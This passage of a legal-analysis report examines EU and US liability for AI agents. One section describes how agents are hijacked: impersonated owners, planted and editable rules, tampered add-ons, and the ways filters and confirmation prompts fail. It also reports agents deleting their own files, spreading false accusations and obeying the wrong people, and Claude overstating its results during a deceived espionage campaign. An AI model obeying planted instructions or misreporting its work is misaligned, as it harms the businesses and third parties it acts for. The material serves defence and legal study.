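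The cut-off date also works better for a kettle, which reaches the market once, than for a cloud-based agent, which the vendor may change every few weeks. Under recital 40, an update creates a new product only if it amounts to a substantial modification. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of a directive's preamble. They help courts interpret the articles but are not binding on their own.) An agent that the furniture shop subscribed to in March may therefore stay under the old law until the vendor substantially modifies it, for example by replacing the model with one that carries new risks. Courts will also have to decide whether each new subscription to the same cloud agent places a new product on the market.

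### Software counts, information does not

Article 4 of the directive defines products as movable items and expressly includes software. Software counts whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the vendor's cloud, and recital 13 gives AI systems as an example. The shop's agent is therefore a product.

Information is not a product, however, which could weaken the claim of the neighbour whom the wardrobe injured. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a painful skin reaction, but the Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The vendor could similarly argue that its agent only gave bad advice about tightening bolts.

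The argument is probably wrong. The examples of information in recital 13 are media files, e-books and source code, all of which have fixed contents that somebody wrote beforehand. But the software generated the tip about the bolts while it was running, and the same recital refers to software causing damage "through its execution". The argument doesn't apply if the agent acts, for example by deleting somebody's family photographs.

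Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. That could matter in cases like Andrew's fitness class, where the user ran an open-source assistant himself. But a vendor that builds a free component into an agent it sells is liable for that component too. Supplying software in exchange for personal data also usually counts as commercial activity.

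### Who counts as the manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, puts their own name on it, or develops it for their own use. The agent vendor qualifies, and so would a shop that built its own agent.

A shop that puts its name and logo on an agent bought from a vendor risks being treated as a manufacturer as well. In *Fennia v Philips* (2022), a case about a coffee machine that caught fire, the Court of Justice held that a company counts as the producer if it lets its trademark appear on the product, even if it doesn't present itself as the maker in any other way. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the new directive's branding rule to businesses that sell agents under their own name. On that reading, they would be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The furniture shop doesn't sell its agent, so it could reply that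 its logo only identifies the shop. A careful shop would also show the vendor's name in the chat window.

The model is a component of the agent, so the model's developer is liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The neighbour can then claim his whole loss from either the developer or the vendor. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the neighbour can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU, but an American vendor that sells an agent directly over the internet may have neither. He would then need a European reseller, which becomes liable if it fails to name its supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month of his request.

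Under Article 8, a business can also become a manufacturer of an agent it bought if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

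If the shop raises its refund limit from €200 to €500, it has only used a setting that the vendor provided. But if it connects the agent to the motorised gate of its collection yard, so that customers can ask to be let in, it adds a risk of physical injury that the vendor's assessment of refunds did not cover. The shop would then probably be the manufacturer of the modified agent. If the vendor had approved the connection, the change would have been within the vendor's control and the vendor would remain responsible. Offering an interface that lets customers attach any tool does not alone count as approval. Even as the manufacturer, the shop could escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the agent that its change did not affect.

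### What makes an agent unsafe enough

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns safety, not quality, so an agent that miscalculates refunds isn't defective in this sense.

Courts must take foreseeable use into account, including use by people who are not concentrating. A vendor therefore can't easily defend a design that is safe only if an employee attentively reads 300 refund requests in one morning. The vendor also can't rely on a notice under the chat window saying that AI makes mistakes, because under recital 31 a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

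The directive also covers products that learn after release. Recital 32 states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The models inside most agents do not learn between updates, but many agents keep notes on earlier conversations. If the shop's agent noted that customers stop complaining once they hear about the bolts, it might offer the tip more often. Its vendor would struggle to argue that this change was unforeseeable, because it chose to give the agent a memory.

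A court judges an ordinary product by the safety people could expect when it reached the market. An agent's vendor can usually update it for as long as the shop uses it, so the court looks instead at the safety people could expect when that control ends. A cloud agent will normally still be under the vendor's control on the day of the accident, so the vendor has to keep up with rising expectations. The directive doesn't require vendors to issue updates, but a vendor that could have supplied a necessary safety update and didn't cannot defend itself by saying that the agent was safe when new. The customer's failure to install an update can excuse a manufacturer, but this will rarely help a vendor that installs its own updates in the cloud.

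The neighbour has a fairly good case under this test, because most people would expect a furniture shop's customer-service system to do more about an unstable wardrobe than close the complaint. If the vendor's next release passes such complaints to an employee, that would show the change was possible, but a better later version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

### Which losses count

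Only human beings, or others acting on their behalf, can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The shop example shows how much these limits exclude.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's €90,000 in treatment costs and lost wages | Yes | The money follows from a personal injury |
| His laptop, crushed by the wardrobe, which he uses at home and for work | Yes | The exclusion is only for property with purely professional use |
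| His client files on that laptop | No | Any professional use of the data rules out a claim |
| A customer's private photographs, deleted by a defective home assistant | Yes | Lost private data counts, unless she can get it back for free |
| The €24,000 in refunds that customers should have received | No | The loss is purely financial |
| The timber supplier's €15,000 | No | The claimant is a company and the loss is purely financial |
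| The €600 that the agent paid out in three instalments | No | The same reasons apply |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No | It was a company's business data |
| The leaked addresses of fifty customers | No | Data protection law deals with leaks separately |

Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears, so damage to even a cheap phone can justify a claim. National law still determines how to calculate damages and whether to compensate pain and suffering.

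The exclusions follow from the directive's purpose, which is to protect people's health and property, so almost none of the real incidents described so far would qualify. Moffatt lost money on a plane ticket, the man who wanted to go to Davos owed a sponsorship fee, and the stranger in Australia lost a place in a queue. The directive will matter much more once agents commonly control doors, vehicles, medicines and household devices.

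### The defences

An agent's manufacturer usually cannot rely on the traditional defence that the product was sound when it left the factory, because that defence does not cover defects caused by software or updates within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, or that it never put the product on the market.

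The development risk defence is more promising. The manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. What the vendor knew is irrelevant. In the wardrobe case, the defect is that the agent closes safety complaints without telling anyone. An afternoon of testing would have revealed this, even though nobody can predict every reply of a language model. The defence fits better if an agent does something that no researcher has observed in any model. Its availability also depends on the country. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, whereas Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

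The model developer would probably use a defence specific to component makers here, arguing that the defect came from the agent's design or from the vendor's instructions to the developer. That argument is strong if the model handles safety complaints sensibly in other companies' agents and the vendor built in an instruction to close every complaint within a minute.

A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was careless, but not because a third party, such as someone who hijacked the agent, also contributed to the damage. Contract terms cannot limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person. The neighbour has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. His right generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly.

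### Getting at the evidence

The neighbour must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. He can prove his broken leg, but his only evidence for the rest may be a screenshot that the customer next door took of her chat. The vendor has the logs and its built-in instructions, the shop has its own instructions and complaint records, and the developer knows which version of the model was running.

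Under Article 9 of the directive, once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may attend a hearing. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, and recital 42 extends disclosure to documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose. A vendor might therefore have to make four million lines of log data understandable rather than simply hand them over. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond the country's existing rules.

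However, the duty applies only to defendants, and the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If the neighbour sues only the vendor, he may have to rely on national procedural rules to get the shop's complaint records. He could also sue the shop, but if it is not a manufacturer, he would need a different legal ground, such as negligence.

Article 10 then helps him with proof. A court presumes that the product was defective if any of the following applies:

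- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use.

The court also presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The most important provision for agents covers claimants who, despite disclosure, face excessive difficulties in proving a defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity. If they show that the one they are struggling to prove is likely, the court must presume it. According to recital 48, claimants need not explain how an AI system works, or even how its characteristics make the case hard to prove. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed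 easier thresholds than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter national rules.

The neighbour could not call a tip about bolts an obvious malfunction, so he would probably rely on the provision about excessive difficulties. If disclosure revealed thirty similar complaints that the agent had closed in the same way, a defect would be likely and the vendor would have to disprove it.

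A vendor that kept no logs has none to disclose. Under recital 46, a product that lacks legally required logging is presumed defective, but the AI Act's logging duties probably won't cover the furniture agent. A court could still hold the missing logs against the vendor, as Yao suggests, by treating them as one reason why proof is excessively difficult.

### What the record must contain

A log entry reading "complaint closed, €20 paid" shows what happened but not why. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain that runs from the source data through retrieval, inference and decision to the action and its effect, with an entry for each handoff between agents. To reconstruct the reply about the wardrobe, an expert would need:

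- the customer's message exactly as the model received it, with any photographs and earlier messages
- every instruction in force at that moment, from both the vendor and the shop, and any documents or stored notes that the agent consulted, in the version of that day
- the exact version of the model and its settings, including how much randomness they allowed
- each tool call, with the amounts or addresses the agent entered, the permission it used and the tool's response
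- any human approval, with the time and what the person could see on the screen
- the final effect, such as the payment made and the message sent

The agent's own written reasoning is worth keeping too, although, as in the PocketOS case, the record of its commands is better evidence.

Even with a complete record, an expert cannot reliably reproduce the event, because a language model's output is usually partly random. The same input can produce sensible advice one time and dangerous advice the next. The expert can, however, run the input a thousand times and count the dangerous replies. That requires access to the same model, and developers retire old versions. A vendor that expects claims should therefore get the developer to promise continued access, or at least store enough test results to show how the old version behaved.

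How long to keep conversations is another problem. The neighbour may sue three years after the accident, while data protection law requires companies to delete personal data that they no longer need. Keeping every conversation for ten years would be hard to justify. It seems a reasonable compromise to keep those that mention danger or injury longer than routine questions about delivery dates, provided that somebody other than the agent checks how it sorts them.

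### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Disclosure and the presumptions help only people who claim under the product liability rules. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. Both companies and individuals could have used it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

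National law therefore still governs fault claims. In Germany, the general rule on negligence protects life, health, property and similar rights, but not money as such. French law has no such limit, so the timber supplier might have a claim against the vendor there, but it would have to prove fault and causation with the evidence it could obtain under French procedure. The neighbour and the supplier could thus sue the same vendor over the same logs, but only the neighbour would benefit from the EU's disclosure rules. The withdrawn directive would have reduced but not removed this difference, because it did not change which losses national law compensates and the supplier's case does not involve a high-risk system.

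Some members of the European Parliament want a new proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews one of them, Brando Benifei, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the governing centrist parties disagree about a new proposal, and quotes a Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Product liability already covers exploding chargers and will soon cover defective software. The stronger case for a new law concerns people and companies that lose money to an agent and cannot find out why.

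### The American position

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which defines a product as tangible personal property and extends the term to other things if people distribute and use them similarly. It excludes services. A cloud agent resembles a product because thousands of customers get the same software, but it also resembles a service because none of them receives a copy.

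American courts have also distinguished products from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate mushrooms they had picked and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product, much as the European court later held about the horseradish column. The Ninth Circuit also remarked that software might be a product.

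*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) applied this distinction to an AI chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also let the claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component, which is relevant to every model developer. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. No jury decided whether the app was defective, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

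By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products. If *Garcia* is a guide, the injured neighbour would have a stronger claim by focusing on the missing handoff to an employee rather than the wording of the reply. Product liability law fits agents that act more easily than chatbots, because deleting a database is not an expression of ideas.

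Even if the agent is a product, the claimant has to show what kind of defect it had. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million, and the maker is liable for it however careful it was. A court would probably treat the agent's strange reply as a problem of design instead, because the agent was the same as every other copy and worked as the vendor had built it.

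To prove a design defect under the Restatement, the neighbour must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the agent was not reasonably safe without it. He could propose an agent that forwards complaints about unstable furniture, at the cost assumed earlier of €60,000 a year for all 400 shops. Proposing a better model would be much harder, because he would need experts to show that somebody could have trained one. Courts applying this test weigh costs against risks in nearly the same way as under the Hand formula, so strict liability for design defects is much less strict than the name suggests. Some states, including California, also let plaintiffs argue in suitable cases that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, which is closer to the European test.

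A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning. The vendor should tell shops if its agent tends to close safety complaints, so they can add a check. A warning is less useful to the neighbour, who never saw the chat, and it does not excuse the vendor from making a reasonable change to the design. As in Europe, purely financial losses generally fall outside product liability, so PocketOS would have to rely on its contracts to recover its losses.

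### Errors that nobody can remove entirely

Both systems assume that one can tell a defective product from a sound one. Suppose an expert sends the complaint about the wobbling wardrobe to the agent 1,000 times, and it gives dangerous advice three times, although nothing in it has malfunctioned. Further training might reduce the number to one but make the agent worse at something else, and no vendor can promise zero. UIC Law Library describes a debate over whether to define defects by average performance, inherent risk or user control.

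In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with a significantly increased risk of failure, even if nobody had shown that particular device to be faulty. Recital 30 of the new directive includes a similar rule for products from the same series. Applied to agents, this means examining a version of the agent rather than a single reply. But the pacemakers' risk was high compared with that of normal pacemakers, and there is no agreed definition of a normal agent.

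One possible standard is to compare the agent with human clerks. Suppose clerks give dangerous advice in 50 of every 100,000 furniture complaints and the agent does so in 20, which makes the agent safer on average. Five of its 20 mistakes might still be ones that no clerk would make, such as telling a customer to remove the bracket that holds a wardrobe to the wall. A person hurt by one of those five could fairly say, despite the agent's better average, that the public does not expect a shop to give such advice. Another possible standard is to compare the agent with its competitors, but all of them might be equally bad.

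A better comparison is between the agent and the same agent with a safeguard that the vendor could have added. An expert can run the same 1,000 complaints through both versions and count the dangerous replies. If a simple rule that forwards any message about loose or falling furniture cuts them from three to nearly none, the version without the rule is defective, even though its model was as good as any on the market. This is the American test of a reasonable alternative design, which focuses on the parts of the agent that the vendor can change.

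A test that depends on whether a better design existed leaves victims with nothing when there was none, which is when liability without fault was supposed to help them. Taken literally, the sentence about unexpected behaviour in recital 32 of the EU Product Liability Directive would close that gap by making manufacturers liable for any harm their unpredictable products cause. But Article 7 still requires a defect, and a recital cannot override an article. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide how unpredictable a product can be before it falls short of the safety the public is entitled to expect.

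## How are agents deceived or hijacked, and how often does it succeed?

An attacker can deceive an agent into misusing its powers, or take control of it through planted instructions, tampered tools or stolen credentials. In a large contest whose results were published in March 2026, attempts to plant instructions succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. Even low rates are a concern because an attacker can usually try again. No known defence stops every attack, and the company best placed to notice an attack is often not the one it harms.

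### Why models confuse data with instructions

When a customer writes to the furniture shop, the agent's software joins the vendor's instructions, the shop's refund rules and the customer's message into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give more weight to the vendor's and the shop's parts, but nothing in the model enforces this. Databases had a similar weakness until programmers learned to send commands separately from customers' data, so that the database never executes the data, but language models have no such separate channel.

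An agent can't ignore every instruction in a message. A shop wants its agent to follow "Please send the replacement to my new address" if the request comes from the person who placed the order. A human clerk would check who is entitled to give that instruction. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, found that agents had no reliable way to do this and tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. They call prompt injection a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. They are probably right that nobody can eliminate it with current models, but training evidently helps, since attacks on the worst model in the March contest succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on the best.

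### False facts and false identities

The simplest deception gives the agent false information without changing its instructions. The customer who sent a fabricated photograph of a cracked table collected €180 this way. The shop could have caught her by asking for the table back or checking how often she had claimed before, but the model developer had no way of knowing what her table looked like.

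A false identity is more dangerous because it gives the liar somebody else's authority. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage, access to a chat server and the ability to run commands on their machines. They invited twenty AI researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks in early 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the assistant Andrew used for his fitness class, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

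One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent refused to cooperate in the channel where it had already talked with the researcher, because it noticed that the account was the same. The researcher then opened a private channel, where the agent had no record of that exchange. This time the agent accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and let the researcher reassign administrator access. In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to report that an invented man was planning violence. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole contact list, and worried recipients replied within minutes. If the man had been real, he would have been a third party with good reason to sue.

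The owner could have reduced this risk by putting his permanent account number in the agent's instructions. Even better, the agent vendor can check the account number in the software around the model and reject owner-only commands from any other account, however persuasive the message is.

Not every impersonation worked. Two agents running on Claude dismissed an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over his accounts. But they confirmed their suspicion by asking the account that the email said was stolen. If the story had been true, the impostor would have reassured them, and the real owner would have had no way to regain access.

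Shapira and colleagues describe eleven successful cases and several unsuccessful ones, but they don't estimate how often agents fail. They were looking for single examples that prove a weakness exists, and they didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Their agents also had far more freedom than a careful business would allow.

### Planted instructions

Prompt injection can reach an agent through anything it reads, such as an email, a web page or a document. Crude versions now often fail. In the same study, an agent rejected commands that a researcher had hidden in encoded text and in a picture, as well as more than a dozen variations on fake administrator tags.

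A researcher succeeded with a slower approach, persuading an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave unusually, along with a list of banned members. When reminded of the rules, the agent tried to talk other agents into shutting down and removed people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

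The vendor of such an agent could stop it from adopting rules that an outsider can edit, or at least alert the owner when the document changes. The owner could have found the link by reading the agent's memory. The document's host saw only an ordinary edit. The furniture shop would face the same problem if its agent consulted a supplier's returns policy online, because the supplier, or anyone who broke into its website, could change the text after the shop had approved it.

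### Tampered tools and stolen credentials

Many agents accept add-ons, some of which are text files that explain how to do a task. The agent reads these files as instructions, so a malicious one doesn't have to trick it into mistaking data for a command. The business that installs an add-on can check where it came from, but the vendor or marketplace that distributes it is better placed to inspect what it does and withdraw it everywhere at once.

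An attacker with stolen credentials may not need to manipulate the model. Someone who has the shop manager's password can tell the agent to send refunds to a new account, and an agent that obeys is working as intended. The shop could prevent this by requiring a second proof of identity at login. The payment company might also notice forty refunds going to one account. The model developer would see only what looked like normal instructions from an authorised person.

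The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance combined several of these methods. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) reports that attackers took $6.34 billion on 29 October 2026 after spending months inside its systems. They used fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and Binance's own internal AI tools. The AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October. It also rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

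In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert says the theft exposed failures in workplace AI security. An internal AI tool is an attractive target because employees trust it and it usually connects to several systems.

Slashdot describes the AI tools as "compromised", which could mean that the attackers planted instructions in them or used them through an engineer's login. Responsibility depends partly on which happened, because the design of the tool matters more in the first case and the protection of the login matters more in the second. Binance was in a good position to prevent both, because it ran the tools and controlled who could use them. Whoever distributed the developer tool might have detected the tampering earlier. Most of what the public knows comes from Binance, which has an interest in presenting the attack as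 hard to stop.

### A user who lies about the purpose

Sometimes the person who gives an agent its task deceives it. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it considers Chinese state-sponsored was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

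Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The attackers claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, while a human operator needed two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the break-in. Claude also overstated its successes, including by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

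The victims could at best see unusual activity on their own networks. Anthropic, as both model developer and agent vendor, could see the requests, which arrived at rates of several per second. It eventually detected the sustained activity, and over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic's own report is the main evidence for all of this, and the company benefits from looking vigilant, although it also concedes that the lie worked long enough for the attackers to launch their campaign. Asking for proof that a client had agreed to the test would have challenged the lie directly, while checking each task on its own would probably have missed it.

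### What the defences leave open

Narrow permissions are the most dependable defence because they work even if the model is completely fooled. If the shop's agent can open only the order of the customer it is talking to, no hidden instruction can make it send out other customers' addresses. The vendor has to offer such settings, and the shop has to use them. Narrow permissions don't prevent misuse of the access that remains, so a hijacked agent could still pay €200 on every order it was allowed to refund. Someone also has to know what access exists. PocketOS didn't know this when it left a powerful token in an unrelated file.

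Requiring confirmation puts a person between the agent and a risky action. The security company Penligent cites an Anthropic finding that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but the figure fits Yao's concern that users get used to such prompts. The person may also see only the agent's summary, which repeats any false facts the agent has accepted. Confirmation also doesn't protect outsiders if the user is the attacker. In the espionage case, the person who approved the important steps wanted the break-in to succeed.

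Filters are separate programs, often AI models, that look for planted instructions in what the agent reads or for suspicious behaviour in what it does. They can stop familiar attacks using few resources. But someone who can test a filter can keep rewording the attack, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt in this way get past published defences. A filter can also check the wrong text. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, one agent refused to reveal a social security number from an email, then disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. A filter on the agent's outgoing messages would have worked better there than one on the researcher's requests.

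The vendor can also separate the part that reads untrusted text from the part that acts. One model reads the customer's email and fills in a form with an order number, a type of complaint and an amount. A second part, which never receives the email, decides whether to pay. A hidden command to send out addresses can't reach the second part, because the form has no field for it. The attacker can still make the first model enter a false amount or the wrong type of complaint, so this design protects against hijacking much better than against deception. It also makes the agent less flexible, since a request to swap two chairs for a bench and pay the difference may not fit the form. Every free-text box added for such cases gives planted instructions another way to reach the second part.

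OpenAI advised in March 2026 that designers should limit the damage from successful manipulation, according to Penligent. For a business deciding what to spend money on, this suggests starting with limits on the agent's permissions and separation of the system's parts, and treating filters as an extra.

### Success rates in tests

The largest early measurement came from a public contest in 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules, and succeeded more than 62,000 times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The average success rate was 5.7% when participants addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when they planted the attack in material the agent would read. It was 36.8% for planted attacks that aimed at a forbidden action rather than a forbidden statement or a leak. These averages are much higher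 than the 3.4% that the totals imply, so the paper evidently counts attempts differently for the totals and the averages. On a selected subset of the contest, most models failed nearly 100% of the time within ten queries.

Newer models are hijacked less often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The earlier contest used different scenarios, so the fall from its 27.1% success rate to 3.2% is only a rough measure of progress.

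Developers also publish results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, the company behind the March contest. According to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), the same card gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026) covers the prompt injection section of the November card for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

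A shop comparing vendors has less evidence to use if their agents run on other companies' models. When VentureBeat compared model developers' disclosures in early 2026, it credited only one with publishing prompt injection figures. Even good figures describe the model in the developer's test environment, not the vendor's finished agent, which may have weaker filters or wider permissions.

### From one attempt to a hundred

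If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The same calculation for the best and worst models in the March contest gives the following results.

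| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Buyers should therefore ask what a published percentage measures. Digital Applied notes that the coding test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, but doesn't say whether 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If it is the share of attempts, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios, the figure already accounts for all 200 attempts, and the agent is far safer than under the first reading.

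Real attempts are rarely independent, so the table may overstate the risk from an attacker who resends the same failed email and understate it from one who learns from each failure. In related tests reported by VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo talked GPT-5.2 out of its safety rules in 4.3% of attempts at baseline and 78.5% in conversations of several turns.

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many businesses, for example by sending one malicious email to each of the vendor's 400 shops in one morning. At 0.5% per attempt, two would succeed on average if the outcomes were independent. But the shops all run the same agent, so an email that works in one may work in most. Each shop sees a single strange complaint and has little reason to investigate. The vendor usually holds the logs, so it could notice the nearly identical messages and block the rest after the first few,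 if it looks for such patterns during the attack.

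## Is the provider still liable when a third party deceived or hijacked the agent?

A provider usually stays liable if its own carelessness, or a defect in its agent, made the attack possible. It can avoid liability if it had no reason to expect that kind of crime, or if no reasonable precaution would have stopped it. Victims who lost only money have a harder time holding the provider liable, whether or not there was an attacker.

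Nobody disputes that the attacker is liable too. Someone who tricks a shop's agent into paying out money has committed fraud and must repay all of it. If the attacker is the customer who sent a fabricated photograph of a table, the shop has her name and delivery address. But someone who hides an instruction in an email may be in another country under a false name, and the accounts that received the money may be empty by the time anyone looks. The people who lent the attacker those accounts are often liable as well, but they often have no money. Victims therefore turn to the companies that built and ran the agent.

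### When a crime frees the careless party

A careless company can argue that the criminal caused the loss and that its own mistake only provided the opportunity. If a court agrees, the crime is a superseding cause and the company owes nothing. Section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the older edition of the American summary of tort law, normally treats a deliberate crime this way. It makes an exception if the company realised, or should have realised, that it was probably creating such an opportunity and that somebody might take it.

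Section 449 covers cases where conduct was careless because of the danger of crime. A locksmith who fits a faulty lock can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the purpose of a lock is to keep burglars out. The newer Restatement (Third) reaches similar results by limiting liability to harm from the risks that made the conduct careless. Suppose the vendor forgot to enforce the furniture shop's €200 refund limit, and an attacker then made the agent send out customers' addresses. Forgetting the limit was careless because it risked improper refunds, so that mistake would not make the vendor liable for the leak.

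In *Dittman v. UPMC* (November 2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied the older rules to computer crime. UPMC, a hospital group, required its staff to provide personal and financial details. Criminals stole the data of all 62,000 current and former employees and used some of it to file fraudulent tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had not encrypted the data properly and lacked adequate firewalls and login checks.

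Two lower courts rejected their negligence claim. The trial court expected hundreds of thousands of similar lawsuits, found no generally accepted standard of care for protecting data, and noted that UPMC was also a victim of the crime. The first appeal court thought it unnecessary to make employers pay for more security when there was "no true way to prevent data breaches altogether".

The Supreme Court disagreed. It considered that UPMC had created the risk of theft by collecting the data and storing it on an internet-connected system without adequate protection. It rejected UPMC's argument that it merely possessed the data and that the criminals had created the danger. The court contrasted UPMC with a landlord, who generally has no duty to protect tenants from criminals because the landlord's conduct does not create that danger. The theft was within the scope of the risk UPMC had created,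 so it did not end UPMC's duty. The employees could also claim purely financial losses, because the duty existed independently of any contract.

The decision has limits. The court had to assume that the employees' allegations were true, so it never found that UPMC had been careless. The ruling binds only courts applying Pennsylvania law, and business groups supporting UPMC argued that most jurisdictions bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. The victims were UPMC's own employees, whereas an agent vendor may have no relationship with the people an attack harms. However, the court based the duty mainly on UPMC's conduct, and that reasoning can extend to strangers.

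### Why prompt injection is a foreseeable crime

A vendor that lets an agent both read strangers' emails and issue refunds has created an opportunity for crime, much as UPMC did. Under the Restatement, someone who holds property that offers "a peculiar temptation" to criminals may have to guard against crime. A program that can send money in response to an email seems to be a good example of such property.

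UPMC rightly argued that a company shouldn't be liable for every crime that might conceivably happen, but prompt injection is a known risk. Developers publish attack success rates, and attacks sometimes succeed against even the best models. A vendor selling an email agent today should expect attackers to plant instructions, even if it can't predict their wording. If an attacker instead bribed a trusted engineer at the vendor's hosting company to rewrite the agent's instructions, that would more plausibly be a superseding cause, provided the vendor had chosen and supervised the company sensibly.

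California's ban on blaming the AI does not prevent a provider from raising this defence, because the attacker is a person.

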